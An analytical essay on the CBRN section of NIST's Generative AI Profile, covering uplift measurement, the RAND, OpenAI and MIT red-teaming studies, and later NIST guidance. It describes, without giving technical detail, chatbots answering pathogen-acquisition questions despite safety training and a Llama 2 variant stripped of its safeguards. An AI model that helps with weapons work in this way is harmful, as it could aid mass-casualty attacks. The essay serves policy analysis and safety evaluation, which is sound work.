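# Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1)

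## What NIST's Generative AI Profile says about CBRN risk

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1) is a guidance document on the risks of generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, audio or other content. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in July 2024. The Profile lists twelve risks in alphabetical order, starting with "CBRN Information or Capabilities", the risk that AI eases access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Section 2.1 covers this risk in four paragraphs, which take up less than a page.

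NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organizations that build or use AI systems. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the guide as voluntary. The framework has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out what could go wrong and where), measure, and manage (act on what has been learned). Each organization decides how much risk to accept, but NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, says that where catastrophic risks are present, developers should safely stop building and deploying the system until they can manage those risks.

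A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting. Examples in NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) include hiring and fair housing. The Generative AI Profile is cross-sectoral, which means it covers a technology that many industries share. For example, a hospital and a bank can use the same language model. After describing the twelve risks, NIST lists suggested actions in tables. The actions are voluntary and numbered, and each is tagged with the risks it addresses.

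President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, which the Federal Register (2023) printed two days later, gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to produce, through NIST, a generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST released the Profile on July 26, 2024, the 270th day. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its performance at dangerous tasks, and the first example was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. NIST quotes that definition in a footnote to the Profile but leaves out the dangerous tasks. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now marks the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. This did not change the Profile's legal force, because the Profile was never binding.

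### How NIST defines risk, and which risks it admits

Risk, for NIST, combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. The agency calls this a "composite measure" and gives no formula. The usual choice is to multiply:

risk = probability × magnitude of harm

Suppose one event has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening each year and would kill a million people, while another is certain to happen every year and kills a hundred. Both have an expected toll of a hundred deaths a year. A low probability therefore does not by itself mean that a risk is small, and a study that addresses only probability covers half of the definition of risk. NIST also warns in its 2023 framework that an inability to measure an AI risk properly implies neither that the risk is high nor that it is low.

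NIST limits the Profile to risks that had an "existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing. It leaves out, for example, "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems" (GAI means generative AI). In the same passage, NIST acknowledges that some known risks are hard to estimate and that the science of measuring AI is immature.

### Uplift, red teams, tacit knowledge and design tools

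Most of the argument over AI and CBRN weapons is about uplift: how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Those other resources are the baseline, usually the internet without a language model. If S is a score for how well people do the task, then

uplift = S(baseline + model) − S(baseline)

The subtraction is needed because a chatbot can give an alarming answer that anyone could have found by searching, in which case the uplift is zero. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), one of the four sources that NIST links to in section 2.1, applies this principle by comparing people who had the internet with people who had both the internet and GPT-4. NIST makes the same point about harm in general in a footnote about bias, where it notes that harm presumes a baseline that the harmful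 thing makes worse.

Uplift varies with the person. A novice, here someone without professional training in the relevant science, has more to learn from a chatbot than a virologist does, but may also be worse at spotting wrong answers. A study with few participants can miss real uplift because it has low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. OpenAI acknowledged that its hundred participants were enough to detect only very large effects.

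A red team is a group of people who play the part of an adversary to find out what a system could do in the wrong hands. NIST uses the term mainly for people who probe an AI system for flaws, such as harmful outputs, often together with its developer. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) instead had red teams play attackers planning an operation, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Comparing the two groups can show whether a model's output helps someone plan an attack, which probing the model for flaws does not show.

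Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is poorly documented or hard to put into words. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, discusses three kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette, and AI assistants may do little to help people acquire it. Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that a scientist could write down but usually does not. Communal tacit knowledge is the combined expertise of people from different fields working on one project. Sandbrink thinks an AI laboratory assistant could make a lack of weak or communal knowledge less of a barrier. The article's main historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, whose lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant written procedures but still failed at a decisive laboratory step.

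Language models learn from large amounts of text, including scientific papers, and answer in text. Design tools learn from scientific data and help design molecules, proteins or organisms. Sandbrink, who introduced the term "biological design tools", argues that language models mainly give more people access to what experts can already do, while design tools extend what the most capable groups can do, and so increase the worst harm they could cause. In terms of NIST's definition of risk, language models chiefly raise the probability of harm and design tools its magnitude. But Sandbrink also expects language models to make design tools easier to use, and design tools to widen access themselves if their designs ever work without laboratory testing.

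Developers can limit misuse of a model with safeguards such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or restricting who has access. These safeguards offer much less protection once a model is open-weight, because anyone can download its trained parameters, run and modify the model, and remove the safeguards. Sandbrink observed in 2023 that both universities and companies often released their biological design tools openly.

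### Section 2.1, claim by claim

NIST defines the CBRN category as easier access to, or synthesis of, harmful information or design capabilities related to CBRN weapons or other dangerous materials. "Synthesis" here means pulling information together, but a few paragraphs later NIST uses the same word for physically making a substance. NIST added "capabilities" to the category's name after the April 2024 draft, which had only "CBRN Information". Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024) discusses the category under that earlier name.

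In footnote 5, NIST suggests sorting the twelve risks into malfunctions of the model, misuse by humans, and harms to society at large, a grouping based partly on a UK-backed international report on AI safety. Data privacy appears in all three groups, but CBRN risk appears only under misuse. The danger NIST has in mind therefore requires a person who wants to do harm, and a better model makes that person more dangerous. The Profile lists confabulation, the confident production of false content, as a separate risk, but in the CBRN case it may hinder an attacker. Sandbrink made that point in 2023 and added that such errors would probably disappear as developers improved their systems.

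Section 2.1 mixes three kinds of claims without labeling them: findings (what somebody has observed), forecasts (what will or may happen), and conditions (what an outcome depends on). NIST cites its sources as hyperlinks, which follow the order of the argument closely enough that readers can match most of them to a claim.

The section opens with a forecast that, in the future, "GAI may enable malicious actors" to more easily access CBRN weapons or relevant knowledge, materials, tools and technologies. NIST appears to cite no source for this sentence. The forecast has no date or probability, and "may" makes it compatible with almost any evidence that anyone could have had in 2024.

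**Public information and untrained people (a finding and a forecast).** NIST next observes that much of the relevant biological and chemical knowledge is already public, and says that language models "could" help people analyze or combine it, particularly people without formal scientific training. The public availability of this knowledge limits how much a model can add, but it also leaves readers with a lot of material to sort through, which language models do well. Sandbrink lists their advantages over a search engine: they combine many sources, adapt the result to a non-expert, and can raise a consideration that the user did not know to ask about.

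The linked source for this statement seems to be *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, a 2023 paper by Soice and colleagues about a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots. The students closely match the phrase "individuals without formal scientific training". Sandbrink pointed out that the exercise had no comparison group looking for the same information on the internet. The exercise can therefore support NIST's use of "could", but it can't show whether chatbots provide uplift beyond internet search.

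The section's central finding is that language models provided "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" in biological threat creation and attack planning, which NIST attributes to recent research. This finding is the only claim in the section that rests on comparisons with a baseline, and the links to OpenAI and RAND appear to support it. NIST takes it to suggest that the best models of the time "do not substantially increase the operational likelihood of such an attack".

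The two sources reach somewhat different conclusions. RAND concluded that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift", too small to be statistically significant, but still read its results as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. It listed reasons why its conclusion differed from RAND's, including that its experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The Profile's phrase "minimal assistance" is a defensible summary of both studies, but it is closer to RAND's conclusion and omits that one of the studies could have missed a moderate effect.

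NIST also draws a conclusion about the likelihood of an attack from studies that measured how well people answered questions or drew up plans. OpenAI stressed that information alone does not make a biological threat and that its study did not test whether anyone could physically build one. NIST rightly signals that its conclusion is an inference by using the word "suggesting", and rightly limits it to the models available when the researchers ran the studies. That limit means the finding will soon be out of date, as OpenAI's study appeared in January 2024, half a year before the Profile.

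The finding covers only biology, and NIST offers no measurement of how much a language model adds to the risk from chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, section 2.1 mentions chemical agents in its remarks on public information, physical production and design tools, but it refers to radiological and nuclear weapons only through the abbreviation "CBRN".

NIST states that making and using chemical or biological agents "will continue to require" relevant expertise along with materials and infrastructure. This is a prediction, with no time limit and no obvious source of its own. The part about materials and infrastructure is hard to dispute, since an agent must be physically made, whatever instructions an AI system provides. The part about expertise is less certain. Sandbrink, whom NIST cites for another point, expects AI systems to help less experienced people through laboratory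 work and perhaps, in the longer run, to direct laboratory robots, which could remove some of the need for hands-on skill. Expertise would still be required, but the attacker might not need to have it.

**Which barriers stop attackers (condition).** The effect of AI on misuse, NIST writes, will depend on what the key barriers are, for instance whether access to information is one of them, and on how well AI helps people past them. This is the most useful sentence in the section, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose an attacker has to find the right information, carry out the laboratory work and obtain the materials, and that the chances of managing each, given success at the steps before, are a, b and c. The chance of succeeding at all three is

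P = a × b × c

A perfect adviser who raises a to 1 increases P by only about 11 percent if a starts at 0.9, but multiplies P by ten if a starts at 0.1. The same model could therefore be nearly irrelevant or very dangerous, depending on attackers' starting value of a, which no test of the model alone can reveal. A model that also coaches people through laboratory work raises b, so a study of information-gathering will understate its effect.

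NIST does not say which case holds. The history that Sandbrink draws on suggests that information was seldom the whole problem. The difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programs, and Iraq probably never used its biological weapons because it doubted they would work and feared retaliation. Sandbrink also suggests that more people may try if AI makes the task look easier, an effect that the formula for P leaves out. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by P, so it can rise even if no single attempt becomes more likely to succeed.

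NIST also makes a forecast about design tools. It says they "may augment" what people can do in chemistry and biology beyond what text-based models offer, and that it will be important to assess their potential for harm as they improve, including the design of novel harmful agents. The link to Sandbrink is almost certainly meant to support this passage. NIST took the abbreviation "BDT" from Sandbrink but uses it for "chemical and biological design tools", while Sandbrink's term covered only systems that learn from biological data. For chemistry, NIST's reference list includes a 2022 paper by Urbina and colleagues on the misuse of drug-discovery software, but section 2.1 does not link to it.

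NIST ends its discussion of CBRN risk by noting that "some of these described capabilities lie beyond the reach of existing GAI tools". It doesn't specify which ones, and the wording leaves open the possibility that others were within reach in 2024. It recommends monitoring how well AI tools can help with planning CBRN weapons and whether generative AI systems are connected to relevant data and tools. OpenAI and RAND studied the first of these. The second would include connections between language models and design tools. OpenAI chose not to test such connections, running GPT-4 without web browsing or data analysis for security reasons, but it conceded that those tools could make the model noticeably more useful.

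### The evidence rule and the future tense

NIST's rule for the Profile excludes risks that may arise only in more advanced future systems. But Section 2.1, on CBRN risk, begins with the words "In the future", unlike the other eleven risk descriptions. NIST describes confabulation as something that systems do now, and its description of information security risk cites reports that language models can already find some software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Its main finding on CBRN weapons is that the models available at the time provided little additional help.

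One can reconcile the two by reading "empirical evidence base" loosely, so that a risk qualifies once researchers have studied it, whatever they found. OpenAI and RAND had run experiments, and a result close to zero is still evidence. This reading is probably the closest to what NIST meant, but it doesn't distinguish risks that people have observed from those they have looked for and not found. A stricter reading, under which the evidence has to show the danger, would have kept the CBRN category out of the Profile in July 2024. But that omission would have been strange, because the president had commissioned the Profile in an order that put CBRN weapons first among the dangers of dual-use models.

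The passage on design tools is harder to justify. Its only apparent source is an article by Sandbrink that sorts possible dangers into types and reports no experiment with a design tool. Sandbrink calls the risks "still largely speculative", and NIST uses the same word, "speculative", for the risks it excludes. The best argument for keeping the passage is that NIST's definition of risk gives great weight to a sufficiently terrible outcome even at a low probability, but the evidence rule makes no exception for severity.

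## How the wording was reached and what NIST has published since

NIST released a draft of the Profile on April 29, 2024, and the final version less than three months later, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. In between, NIST asked the public to comment on the draft and on three others prepared for President Biden's executive order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research group that specializes in pandemics and biological weapons, replied in a letter of June 2, 2024. The letter quotes the draft's definition of the CBRN category and a passage on design tools, so readers can compare both with the final text.

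| | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "CBRN Information" | "CBRN Information or Capabilities" |
| What AI might provide | "materially nefarious information" | the same, "or design capabilities" |
| How | lower "barriers to entry or eased access" | "Eased access to or synthesis of" |
| Besides CBRN weapons | "other dangerous biological materials" | "other dangerous materials or agents" |
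| Design tools | might help create novel weapons, "posing risks to society or national security" | "may augment design capabilities"; important to assess for harm |
| Monitoring | "should be carefully monitored" | assessments "would be enhanced by monitoring" |

The final definition covers help with designing a weapon as well as facts about one, but NIST removed the phrase "barriers to entry", which was loose enough to cover any kind of help, including help at the laboratory bench. NIST also softened the passage on design tools. The draft said these tools were worrying because they might produce information that nobody could look up. That is an argument about uplift, since an internet search is little help with a weapon that nobody has described yet. The final text mentions novel agents without this explanation. It also no longer says that anyone "should" monitor the danger, only that monitoring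 would improve assessments.

### What the Johns Hopkins letter asked for

In a letter, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to rename the category "CBRN Capabilities", split it into four, or both. NIST's new name partly matches that request, but this doesn't show that the letter caused the change, because NIST had plenty of other advice. Schuett, Williams and colleagues mention in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that their institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, also commented on the draft Profile. NIST credits a public working group and several requests for information.

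According to the Johns Hopkins letter, the draft definition was too broad because it would cover harmless material, such as general facts about a naturally occurring bacterium that is also a known weapon. This is slightly unfair to NIST, which had written "materially nefarious information", because the Center left out "materially nefarious" when it made this objection. Still, NIST does not say in the definition what makes information materially nefarious, which a company would need to know to filter its training data. The Center also complained that "dangerous biological materials" could mean anything from a reagent that gives one person a severe allergic reaction to a pathogen that could start a pandemic. NIST's final phrase, "dangerous materials or agents", is even broader.

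The more important objection was that the definition was also too narrow. An AI system might tutor a novice through the practical difficulties of laboratory biology, or run robots that make a pathogen without anyone doing the lab work. Neither is a matter of access to information. An attacker needs information, laboratory work and materials to succeed, and the draft definition dealt mainly with the first, while the Center was also worried about the second. Adding "design capabilities" doesn't fix this, because designing an agent is different from making one. Section 2.1 mentions production, but the definition at the front of the Profile does not. The Center referred NIST to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which discusses hands-on expertise and links to automated laboratory equipment.

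NIST did not split the category. The Center had argued for splitting it because the four hazards call for different precautions. It said that biological design tools were advancing rapidly, while radiological and nuclear design tools were not arriving at the same pace. The Center said it has expertise in biological risks and did not comment on the other threats. With a single category, readers can't tell from an action's tag alone whether NIST had pathogens or nuclear material in mind. NIST also set no priorities within the category. The Center had wanted organizations to start with the worst cases, such as models that make it much easier to bring back extinct viruses or create new pandemic pathogens, before trying to assess every possible misuse of biology.

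The letter's other main recommendation was that the Profile include actions for organizations to take at every stage of a model's life. The four draft actions the Center singled out all concerned keeping CBRN information out of training data or checking how much was there. The Center wanted more than this partly because filtering the data achieves less once a model is open-weight. Its example was Evo, a biological design tool whose developers had left a large group of viruses out of the training data. Less than a month after the release, somebody had trained it further on data from a class of viruses that infect humans. On this point the final Profile comes closer to what the Center wanted, since its CBRN actions include testing before and after release.

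The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also urged NIST to have organizations plan for more capable models. It pointed out that no study had yet measured how much a language model helps when it is deliberately trained on relevant data, such as virology papers, or used with a design tool. The RAND study that NIST used is also weak evidence about models whose weights an attacker has downloaded and altered, because its red teams used models that developers served over an interface. The Center cited MIT researchers who had removed safeguards from an open-weight model for $200 in computing costs. OpenAI's study partly addresses this objection because it used an unrestricted GPT-4, but a model that answers freely may still know less than one with extra training. NIST limits its finding by date, but not by how people accessed the models.

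### AI 800-1, a separate guide to misuse

On the day it released the Profile, NIST published the first draft of AI 800-1, a guide to preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote the draft. NIST had set up the institute to continue the work that the executive order began. Like the Profile, AI 800-1 is voluntary, but it covers only deliberate misuse and is mainly for the companies that build the models.

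The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on January 15, 2025. More than 70 experts had commented on the first, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The Institute added a sixteen-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse and an appendix on cyberattacks, but none on radiological or nuclear weapons. The main text gives developers seven objectives: to identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from unauthorized access, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they manage the risk.

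The Institute's guide handles future risks more clearly than the Profile does. It explicitly covers "potential future misuse harms", giving the example of a model that helps someone develop a biological or chemical weapon. It also covers current harms, such as AI-generated sexual images of children. The Institute therefore did not have to justify including CBRN weapons despite a rule against speculative risks.

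It also defined what developers should be measuring. The guide applies to marginal risk, meaning the additional or novel risk that a model introduces:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

Marginal risk resembles uplift, but it concerns harm rather than how well people do a task. A large uplift can raise the chance of a successful attack only slightly. Suppose a model doubles an attacker's chance of finding the right information, from 0.4 to 0.8, while the chances of managing the laboratory work and of obtaining the materials stay at 0.01 each. The chance of success then rises from 4 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000. A study of information-gathering would report a very large effect, yet the attack would still almost certainly fail. Whether the extra 4 in 100,000 matters depends on how many people try and how much harm one success would do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise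 notes that causing harm often takes a chain of tasks, that a model may help with only some of them, and that existing controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model does.

The Institute is more candid about the limits of testing than NIST was in section 2.1. It warns that cheap early tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm. Realistic tests may be too dangerous or unethical to run, and developers may be unable to find qualified people to run them, since knowledge about chemical and biological weapons is often closely guarded. The Institute also warns that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist for checking whether they would hold up in real conditions. If these warnings are right, both reassuring and alarming results should be treated with caution.

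Some of the additions match outside requests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, had asked for a section on large biological models, and the new appendix at least covers the subject. The Center had also wanted the Institute either to include accidents or to make clear that it was excluding them, and a footnote in the second draft excludes them.

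The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that red-teaming a biological model may produce dangerous knowledge that nobody had before. With a chatbot, a red team checks whether non-experts can get dangerous knowledge that experts already have. Even an expert may be unable to tell from a designed sequence whether it would be harmful, and finding out could take a risky laboratory experiment. The Center suggested testing the model's ability on harmless stand-ins instead. That seems sensible, though somebody would still have to show that skill with the stand-ins predicts skill with the dangerous cases.

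Other commenters asked for different changes. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked the Institute to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots. It also asked for a way to report misuse after a model's release. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the expanded guidance but listed five changes, starting with risk thresholds. Thresholds matter for CBRN weapons in particular, because a developer can measure marginal risk very carefully and still release the model if nobody has decided beforehand how much risk is too much.

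### The October 2024 questions about design tools

AI 800-1 leaves out models that are not general-purpose, although the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that many smaller, specialized ones "can also be misused in harmful ways". Many design tools belong to that group. The Institute addressed them separately, between the two drafts, in a request for information published on October 4, 2024. *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* covers models that help with the "analysis, prediction, or generation" of new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions, which is a wider category than the Profile's "design tools". The Johns Hopkins Center had pointed out a few weeks earlier, in its comments on AI 800-1, that a model that uses a pathogen's genome to predict how a disease will spread could be misused even though it does not design anything.

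In July, NIST had called it important to assess the dangers of these models. In October, its Institute asked the public basic questions about how to do so, including what methods existed and how to test a model that has a legitimate purpose but might still produce a harmful design.

Other questions covered ways to prevent misuse, the effect on existing defenses such as DNA order screening, and research needs. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also asked about models working together or running an automated laboratory without human intervention. The Johns Hopkins letter had described a similar gap in the Profile. Comments were due on December 3, six weeks before the second draft of AI 800-1 came out with its chemical and biological appendix.

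### What became of AI 800-1 and the Profile

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, five days after the second draft of AI 800-1 was released. The revocation did not automatically end the project, because the Institute had also cited a federal statute and a national security memorandum as foundations for it. Comments closed on March 15, 2025. As of December 2026, NIST's public pages show no final edition, and the second draft appears to be the last.

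The Institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on standards, national security and competitiveness, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). That document covers AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. Its definition of an incident excludes actions directed by an adversary, so it does not replace guidance on people who misuse a model to build weapons.

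NIST now often writes "super intelligence" (SI) where it used to write "artificial intelligence", and it has begun to number its documents differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Hamin and four co-authors, is a draft numbered SP 2400-102, and in its announcement NIST calls the AI 100-2 series that the draft builds on "historical". On November 24, 2026, the agency opened comments on another draft, SP 2400-801, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). If the numbering follows the same pattern, SP 2400-801 may replace AI 800-1, though its title suggests a narrower subject. It is still the most relevant new document for section 2.1, whose main finding concerns uplift. Comments close on February 22, 2027, so developers will not have a final version before then.

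NIST left the Profile unchanged after the October 2023 order was revoked. In January 2025, NIST still described the Profile on its framework page as partly a response to the order. By June 2026, NIST had removed that description from the page but still offered the July 2024 edition. When NIST updated its catalog entry for the Profile in April 2026, it kept an abstract that says the document was written "pursuant to" the order.

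NIST is revising the parent framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). On the framework's page, the agency explains that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. If NIST applied the same instruction to the Profile, it would have to rework the entries on information integrity and perhaps those on bias and the environment. The instruction does not concern CBRN weapons. In April 2026 NIST also announced plans for a new profile for critical infrastructure.

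In the Profile, NIST promised that future revisions would add risks and actions as "empirical evidence indicates additional risks". NIST had published no revision of section 2.1 by December 2026.

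## Demonstrations without a comparison group

Section 2.1 therefore still rests on the four sources that NIST linked to in July 2024. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) is the earliest. It describes one hour in a class called Safeguarding the Future at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and examines whether chatbots would help people without scientific training to cause a pandemic.

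Three groups of three or four students and instructors took part. People with graduate training in the sciences did not participate. Each group shared one computer for the chatbots, which included GPT-4 (with a limit of 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models. Students could also run ordinary searches on their own devices. At the end of the hour each group reported what it had found, and the researchers wrote the paper from those reports.

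The groups obtained the names of four viruses that might cause a pandemic, an outline of how scientists make such viruses, links to published laboratory instructions, and ideas about where someone could get materials or hire skilled help. Soice and colleagues judged that an expert would have pointed to the same instructions. They concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identify pandemic-class agents, language models will make them "widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training. They proposed outside testing of new models, screening of DNA orders, and removing the most dangerous papers from training data. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) reported the exercise the same month and warned that AI and genetic engineering had "dramatically reduced the skills, money and time" needed to cause a catastrophe.

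Soice and colleagues also acknowledge that this was an informal "qualitative classroom exercise". They did not pre-register it, which would have meant recording in advance what they would measure, and they did not repeat prompts or keep detailed records. The students had already heard experts talk about biological risk, so they knew more about the subject than most people. The chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. None of the four viruses offered an especially likely route to one, and the chatbots did not mention a serious obstacle to making one of the viruses.

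Soice and colleagues attribute this shortfall mainly to how little is publicly known about which viruses would work, and much less to the chatbots. They may be right, but the exercise provides little evidence for this, because the students ran out of time before they could ask for help with any laboratory procedure, and the work was beyond their skills anyway.

### What an internet-only group would have added

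Estimating uplift requires a score with the model and a score without it, and people who have both chatbots and search engines can supply only the first. Suppose the MIT groups had found 7 out of 10 necessary pieces of information (the paper contains no such score). The uplift would be 7 if similar students with only the internet would have found none, and −3 if they would have found all ten. Uplift can be negative because chatbots give false answers, which take time to check. The exercise therefore can't show whether chatbots were a great help, no help, or a mild hindrance. Since nobody kept detailed records, readers also can't tell which findings came from a chatbot and which from a search.

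A comparison group would also have accounted for advantages unrelated to AI. The participants were MIT students, whom Soice and colleagues describe as highly intelligent, taking a course on this subject with instructors sitting among them. If the researchers had split the class at random and given half of it only the internet, both halves would have had roughly the same advantages, so comparing their results would have canceled those advantages out.

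Soice and colleagues nonetheless wrote that their results demonstrate that AI "can exacerbate catastrophic biological risks". Showing that AI makes a risk worse requires a comparison with the risk without AI, and the exercise had no comparison group. Sandbrink, who raised this objection, left open whether the language models of the time were better than search engines at teaching this material.

A demonstration is still good evidence for claims that don't involve a comparison. The chatbots gave most of their answers freely. Two groups got past occasional refusals, and the third had none. Developers had trained some of these chatbots to withhold harmful information, and the demonstration showed that this training had failed. A comparison group using only the internet could not have changed this finding. The finding would be stronger if Soice and colleagues had reported which chatbot gave which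 answer, because some of the open-source models may have had little safety training.

The exercise also shows that untrained people could put together such an outline within an hour. The speed matters because a plan that takes an hour is open to people who would never spend a month on it. But it is unknown how long the participants would have needed with a search engine.

### Expert red-teaming of GPT-4

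Three months earlier, in March 2023, OpenAI had published a similar kind of evidence in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks released with GPT-4. NIST lists it among the Profile's references but does not link to it in section 2.1. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50 to probe the model, including early versions with few safeguards. Only some of them worked on weapons, and others came from fields such as law, education and healthcare. Their tests covered all four parts of CBRN, whereas the main finding in section 2.1 covers only biology.

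Unlike the MIT class, the red team compared the model with search engines. The experts put questions to both and found that research went faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. This comes closer to measuring uplift than the other early demonstrations, but still not very close. The experts chose the questions themselves, and OpenAI does not report the number of questions or testers, the average time saved, or what happened in the cases where GPT-4 did not save several hours.

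When OpenAI later timed people in a controlled trial, it found no evidence that GPT-4 made them faster. Each task in the trial took only 20 to 30 minutes on average, so nobody could have saved several hours, and the result doesn't flatly contradict the red team's account.

OpenAI thought GPT-4's information would be most useful to individuals and non-state actors "who do not have access to formal scientific training". NIST's Profile uses a very similar phrase, "individuals without formal scientific training or expertise", which may well have come from the GPT-4 system card. But the testers were experts, who gave a professional opinion about how novices would fare without watching any novices try. A novice may spend a week acting on a bad answer that an expert could reject at a glance.

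The experts often found GPT-4's output too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI added that access to GPT-4 alone is not enough to produce a weapon, and that the red team had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for that purpose. OpenAI warned in the card, which it also appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), that the red-teaming was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". It also suspected that its way of choosing experts favored the dangers that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

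### A model with its safeguards removed

In October 2023 a team that included Soice and Kevin Esvelt, the MIT geneticist who conceived the classroom exercise, ran a more structured exercise, described in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger et al., 2023). The team recruited 17 people from the Boston area, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, who spent one to three hours trying to learn how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic.

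Gopal and colleagues used the standard version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and a version that an outside developer had altered to answer any question. The alteration cost about $200, the figure that the Johns Hopkins Center later quoted to NIST. The researchers gave the altered version some further training on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference.

The researchers told participants to be open about their pretended malicious intentions, and 11 of the 17 consistently were. This was meant to imitate a future in which safeguards work well and a model refuses to help someone who announces a plan for mass murder. The standard Llama 2 nearly always refused. The altered version, which represented a well-protected model after someone had downloaded it and removed the safeguards, nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants found it much more helpful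 than the standard version.

None of the participants obtained everything they needed, though one came very close. The researchers then asked the altered model the questions the participants had missed, and it could answer them. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models will spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards are.

The comparison in this study is between two models, so it measures what removing the safeguards does:

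effect of removing safeguards = S(altered model) − S(standard model)

This could be large even if the altered model were no better than a search engine. The researchers' design was close to a proper uplift study. The standard version refused almost everything, so people with only that version and free use of the web would have been close to an internet-only comparison group. But every participant used both versions side by side, and what they learned from one shaped what they asked the other.

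The scoring has a further problem. Gopal and colleagues judged the chats against a private checklist drawn from online resources and scientific publications, so a patient searcher could in principle have found all the necessary information. Unlike the participants, the researchers also knew what to ask when they filled in the gaps. Participants lost considerable time to invented citations and false facts.

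*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) checks seven studies of misuse against six steps that a full risk assessment should contain, such as describing the existing risk and giving evidence of marginal risk. Gopal and colleagues' study lacks four of the six, including these two. The paper adds that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but such an analysis can't establish on its own that open models increase the risk to society.

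Another sensible baseline, besides the internet, is a model kept behind a company's own interface. Someone deciding whether to release a model's weights may want to know how much risk that would add. The study does better on this question because it uses the standard Llama 2 as a stand-in for the closed model. But it assumes that closed models refuse reliably, and the MIT students had shown four months earlier that chatbots from major companies often did not. The extra danger from open weights in 2023 was therefore probably smaller than the contrast between the two versions suggests.

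Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information is already on the internet. They replied that they had never claimed language models provide information nobody could get elsewhere. People use chatbots for things they could have looked up because it is easier, they argued, and "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." This is a good answer to the view that public information must be harmless, and it fits Sandbrink's worry that more people may try if the task looks easier.

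Still, researchers can measure ease if they have a comparison group. Participants in OpenAI's later trial rated the difficulty of their tasks, and the ratings did not differ significantly between people with GPT-4 and people without it. Neither study tested whether having a chatbot would make someone more likely to try in the first place, which is harder to test.

### What replaced them, and what NIST made of them

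These demonstrations were the main evidence only briefly. By the end of January 2024, RAND and OpenAI had both published controlled studies with an internet-only group. OpenAI introduced its trial by citing Soice and colleagues, Gopal and colleagues and its own system card as evidence that models can share information relevant to biological threats, but said that these sources did not make clear whether models improve on existing resources. It recognized only RAND's study as a data point on that question, and so gave no weight to its own red team's comparison with search engines.

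The three works are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and later models may be more useful to an attacker, better at refusing, or both.

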